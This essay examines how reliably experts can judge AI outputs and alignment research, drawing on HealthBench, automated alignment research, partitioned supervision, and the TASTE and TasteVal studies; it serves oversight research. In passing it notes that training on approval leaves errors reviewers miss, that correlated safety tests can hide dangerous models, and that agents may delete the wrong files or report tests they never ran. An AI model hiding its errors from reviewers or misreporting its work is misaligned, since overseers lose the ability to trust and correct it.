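Errors accumulate quickly if the conclusion needs every part to be right. If ten sub-judgments are independent and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right 35% of the time. For all ten to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

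Physicians grading HealthBench answers probably fell well short of that. If every disagreement between them came from a random mistake, each would be wrong on about 13% of criteria, and ten such judgments would all be right only 25% of the time. A rubric score averages over many criteria, so a few mistakes shift it only slightly. But an argument that a system is safe to release may fail if a single step is false.

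If the ten judgments shared all their mistakes, all ten would be right 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, all ten would be wrong, and checking one against another would not reveal the problem.

Dividing a task also doesn't remove the disagreement. For the amlodipine answer, the parts might be whether ankle swelling is a common side effect, whether the suggested dose is within the permitted range, whether the man mentioned other symptoms, and whether the warning is urgent enough. A judge can check the first two against official drug information and the third against the man's message. The physicians disagreed on the fourth. It could be divided again into how likely heart failure is, how quickly it might get worse, and how much an unnecessary visit matters, but the last is still a matter of preference.

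In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has many such parts. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next, more capable model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is easy to verify and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

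One example is inferring a model's behaviour after release from test results. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then have to judge how strong this evidence is.

Another hard judgment is how to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All five miss it once in 100,000 cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they share a flaw that makes them fail together. Reviewers could therefore judge every test correctly and still get the combined miss rate wrong by a factor of 10,000. Breaking up the task doesn't help, because the difficulty is in judging how the parts fit together. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that neither debate nor decomposition solves this problem well. Their doubts about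 debate carry some weight, because one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose it.

They also expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and agents built from the same model may all make the same ones. Other sciences correct bad judgment through experience, as physics did when experiments undermined the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. In alignment, that experience could be the release of a dangerous system.

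Bowkis and colleagues argue this without estimating how often experts would misjudge these tasks, or how far the errors would change a decision about release. Their two definitions can also differ on which tasks they cover, which makes it harder to locate the dangerous tasks by counting split grades. The count could miss tasks on which experts agree but are all wrong, and include tasks on which half of them are right.

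### Asking specialists what the answer is not

A specialist who can't name the right answer may still be able to reject a wrong one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use these rejections to estimate a model's accuracy without a full answer key.

Suppose a multiple-choice question offers four causes for a patient's swollen ankles: a drug side effect, heart failure, kidney disease and a vein problem. The researchers pick one at random, say heart failure, and ask a cardiologist whether it is the answer. If she says yes, they have an ordinary label. If she says no, they have ruled out that option and can check whether the model chose it.

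With K options, the formula is:

Accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option)

A question with K options has K − 1 wrong ones, and the ruled-out option is chosen at random from these. On average, the model picks it in one of every K − 1 mistakes, so multiplying the number of times this happens by K − 1 gives the total number of mistakes. Yin and colleagues write the formula for accuracy as (K − 1) × q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option. This is equal to 1 − (K − 1) × (1 − q). For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on questions with four options picks the ruled-out one about 3.3% of the time, and 1 − 3 × 3.3% is about 90%.

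The multiplication also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. Suppose 5% of their rejections remove the right answer, independently of what the model chose. The model that is 90% accurate now picks a ruled-out option in 7.7% of cases, 3.2% because of its own errors and 4.5% because of the specialists' errors, so it appears to be 77% accurate. If 5% of the answers in an ordinary answer key were wrong, the same model would score about 86%. With ten options instead of four, the rejection method would estimate its accuracy at 50%.

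In practice, the rejections may be more reliable than that. Under random assignment, only a quarter of the questions go to the specialist whose option is correct, and the other specialists are almost always right to reject theirs. For 5% of rejections to be mistaken, specialists would have to miss their own disease about 16% of the time. If they missed it 5% of the time, the model that is 90% accurate would appear to be about 86% accurate.

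The random choice of option is essential because specialists who could choose what to reject would tend to pick the most obviously wrong option, which the model would also avoid. The model would then look better than it is, and could even appear perfect. Yin and colleagues' procedure prevents this as long as every specialist replies. If specialists abstain on hard questions, as physicians did in MedQADE, the remaining questions are easier and the estimate is too high.

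Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. With four options and a model that is right 90% of the time, it takes about 3.2 times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. For a model that is right half the time, it takes five times as many. The method may still be worthwhile if nobody can supply the full answers.

Yin and colleagues ask only one specialist about each question, so their data cannot show whether two cardiologists would disagree. The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. A cardiologist reading the man's message could not rule out heart failure without examining him, and no list of options covers how urgent the warning should be.

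### From physicians to alignment researchers

Most of the evidence about expert disagreement comes from medicine, and the people who judge alignment research may agree with each other more or less often than physicians do. The best direct evidence is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two in the other pair. This avoided overstating agreement by comparing partners who had just talked.

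| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so before any filtering the researchers' preferences barely predicted one another's. Baig and colleagues credit the improvement to discussion and confidence together, but the table gives clearer evidence for the effect of confidence. Discussion didn't raise agreement across all preferences, and the rise from 59% to 68% is based on only 76 and 65 comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

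Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and looked for the causes of disagreement. In 28% of cases the cause was a misreading, a confusing text or an unclear prompt, much like the missing context that divides physicians. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

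The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter method, which used only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. The others scored about 41% or higher, all close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgment.

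The ceiling on these scores is below 100%. If two researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score about 87%, which is still well above Fable 5's score.

Part of the gap arose because the models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more closely, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it matched the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt.

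The test can't show whether the researchers' preferences are sound, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones lead to useful results. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored research judgment by results. Models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same separate coding agent carried them out for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert at about a thirtieth of the cost. The expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing, though the 95% interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

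The contrast may mean that models have better research judgment than their agreement with experts suggests, but the two tests also require different skills. *TasteVal* sets the problem and measures progress on it, while *TASTE* tests judgment about which problem and approach are worth pursuing. A model could be excellent at the first and poor at the second. The comparison does show that, even in AI research, researchers can sometimes measure an outcome instead of relying on an expert's opinion, and that doing so may change how people and models rank.

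### Whether alignment is harder to judge than medicine

Expert judgment is probably easier to rely on in medicine than in alignment. Physicians share years of training, can consult guidelines and eventually see what happens to many of their patients. Alignment is a much younger field, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, its researchers can't safely observe the outcome that matters most. Pairs of physicians agreed on about 78% of HealthBench cases (a kappa of roughly 0.38). If chance agreement is 50%, the safety researchers' 53% agreement gives a kappa of 0.06. On these figures, the medical results would overstate how much experts agree about alignment.

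The comparison isn't quite fair. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and several rounds of selection had already removed the weak ones, so the researchers may have been choosing between proposals of similar quality. Physicians, too, agree less when the answers are similar. Whether a proposal is worth months of work is also a broader question than whether a reply meets a written criterion.

Oversight may also need much less than a full ranking of research ideas. A supervisor may only have to notice clear failures, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files or reporting a test it never ran. Experts agree well on those. Two physicians had a kappa of 0.94 on whether a model had given in to a patient's demand, and pathologists agreed with an expert panel on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of atypia cases.

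Asking experts for comparisons instead of scores is a less convincing remedy, because the 53% agreement in *TASTE* was already on which of two proposals was better. Agreement was high only when a researcher was confident and saw a large difference, which happened in fewer than 20 of the roughly 350 comparisons made after discussion. A developer who trusted experts only in such cases would have reliable verdicts on about one comparison in twenty.

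That share may also shrink as models improve. Training removes clear failures first, because graders agree about them and penalise them consistently. The remaining answers are closer in quality, and their faults are harder to see. Med-PaLM 2 reached this point in 2023, when its researchers had to turn to direct comparisons.
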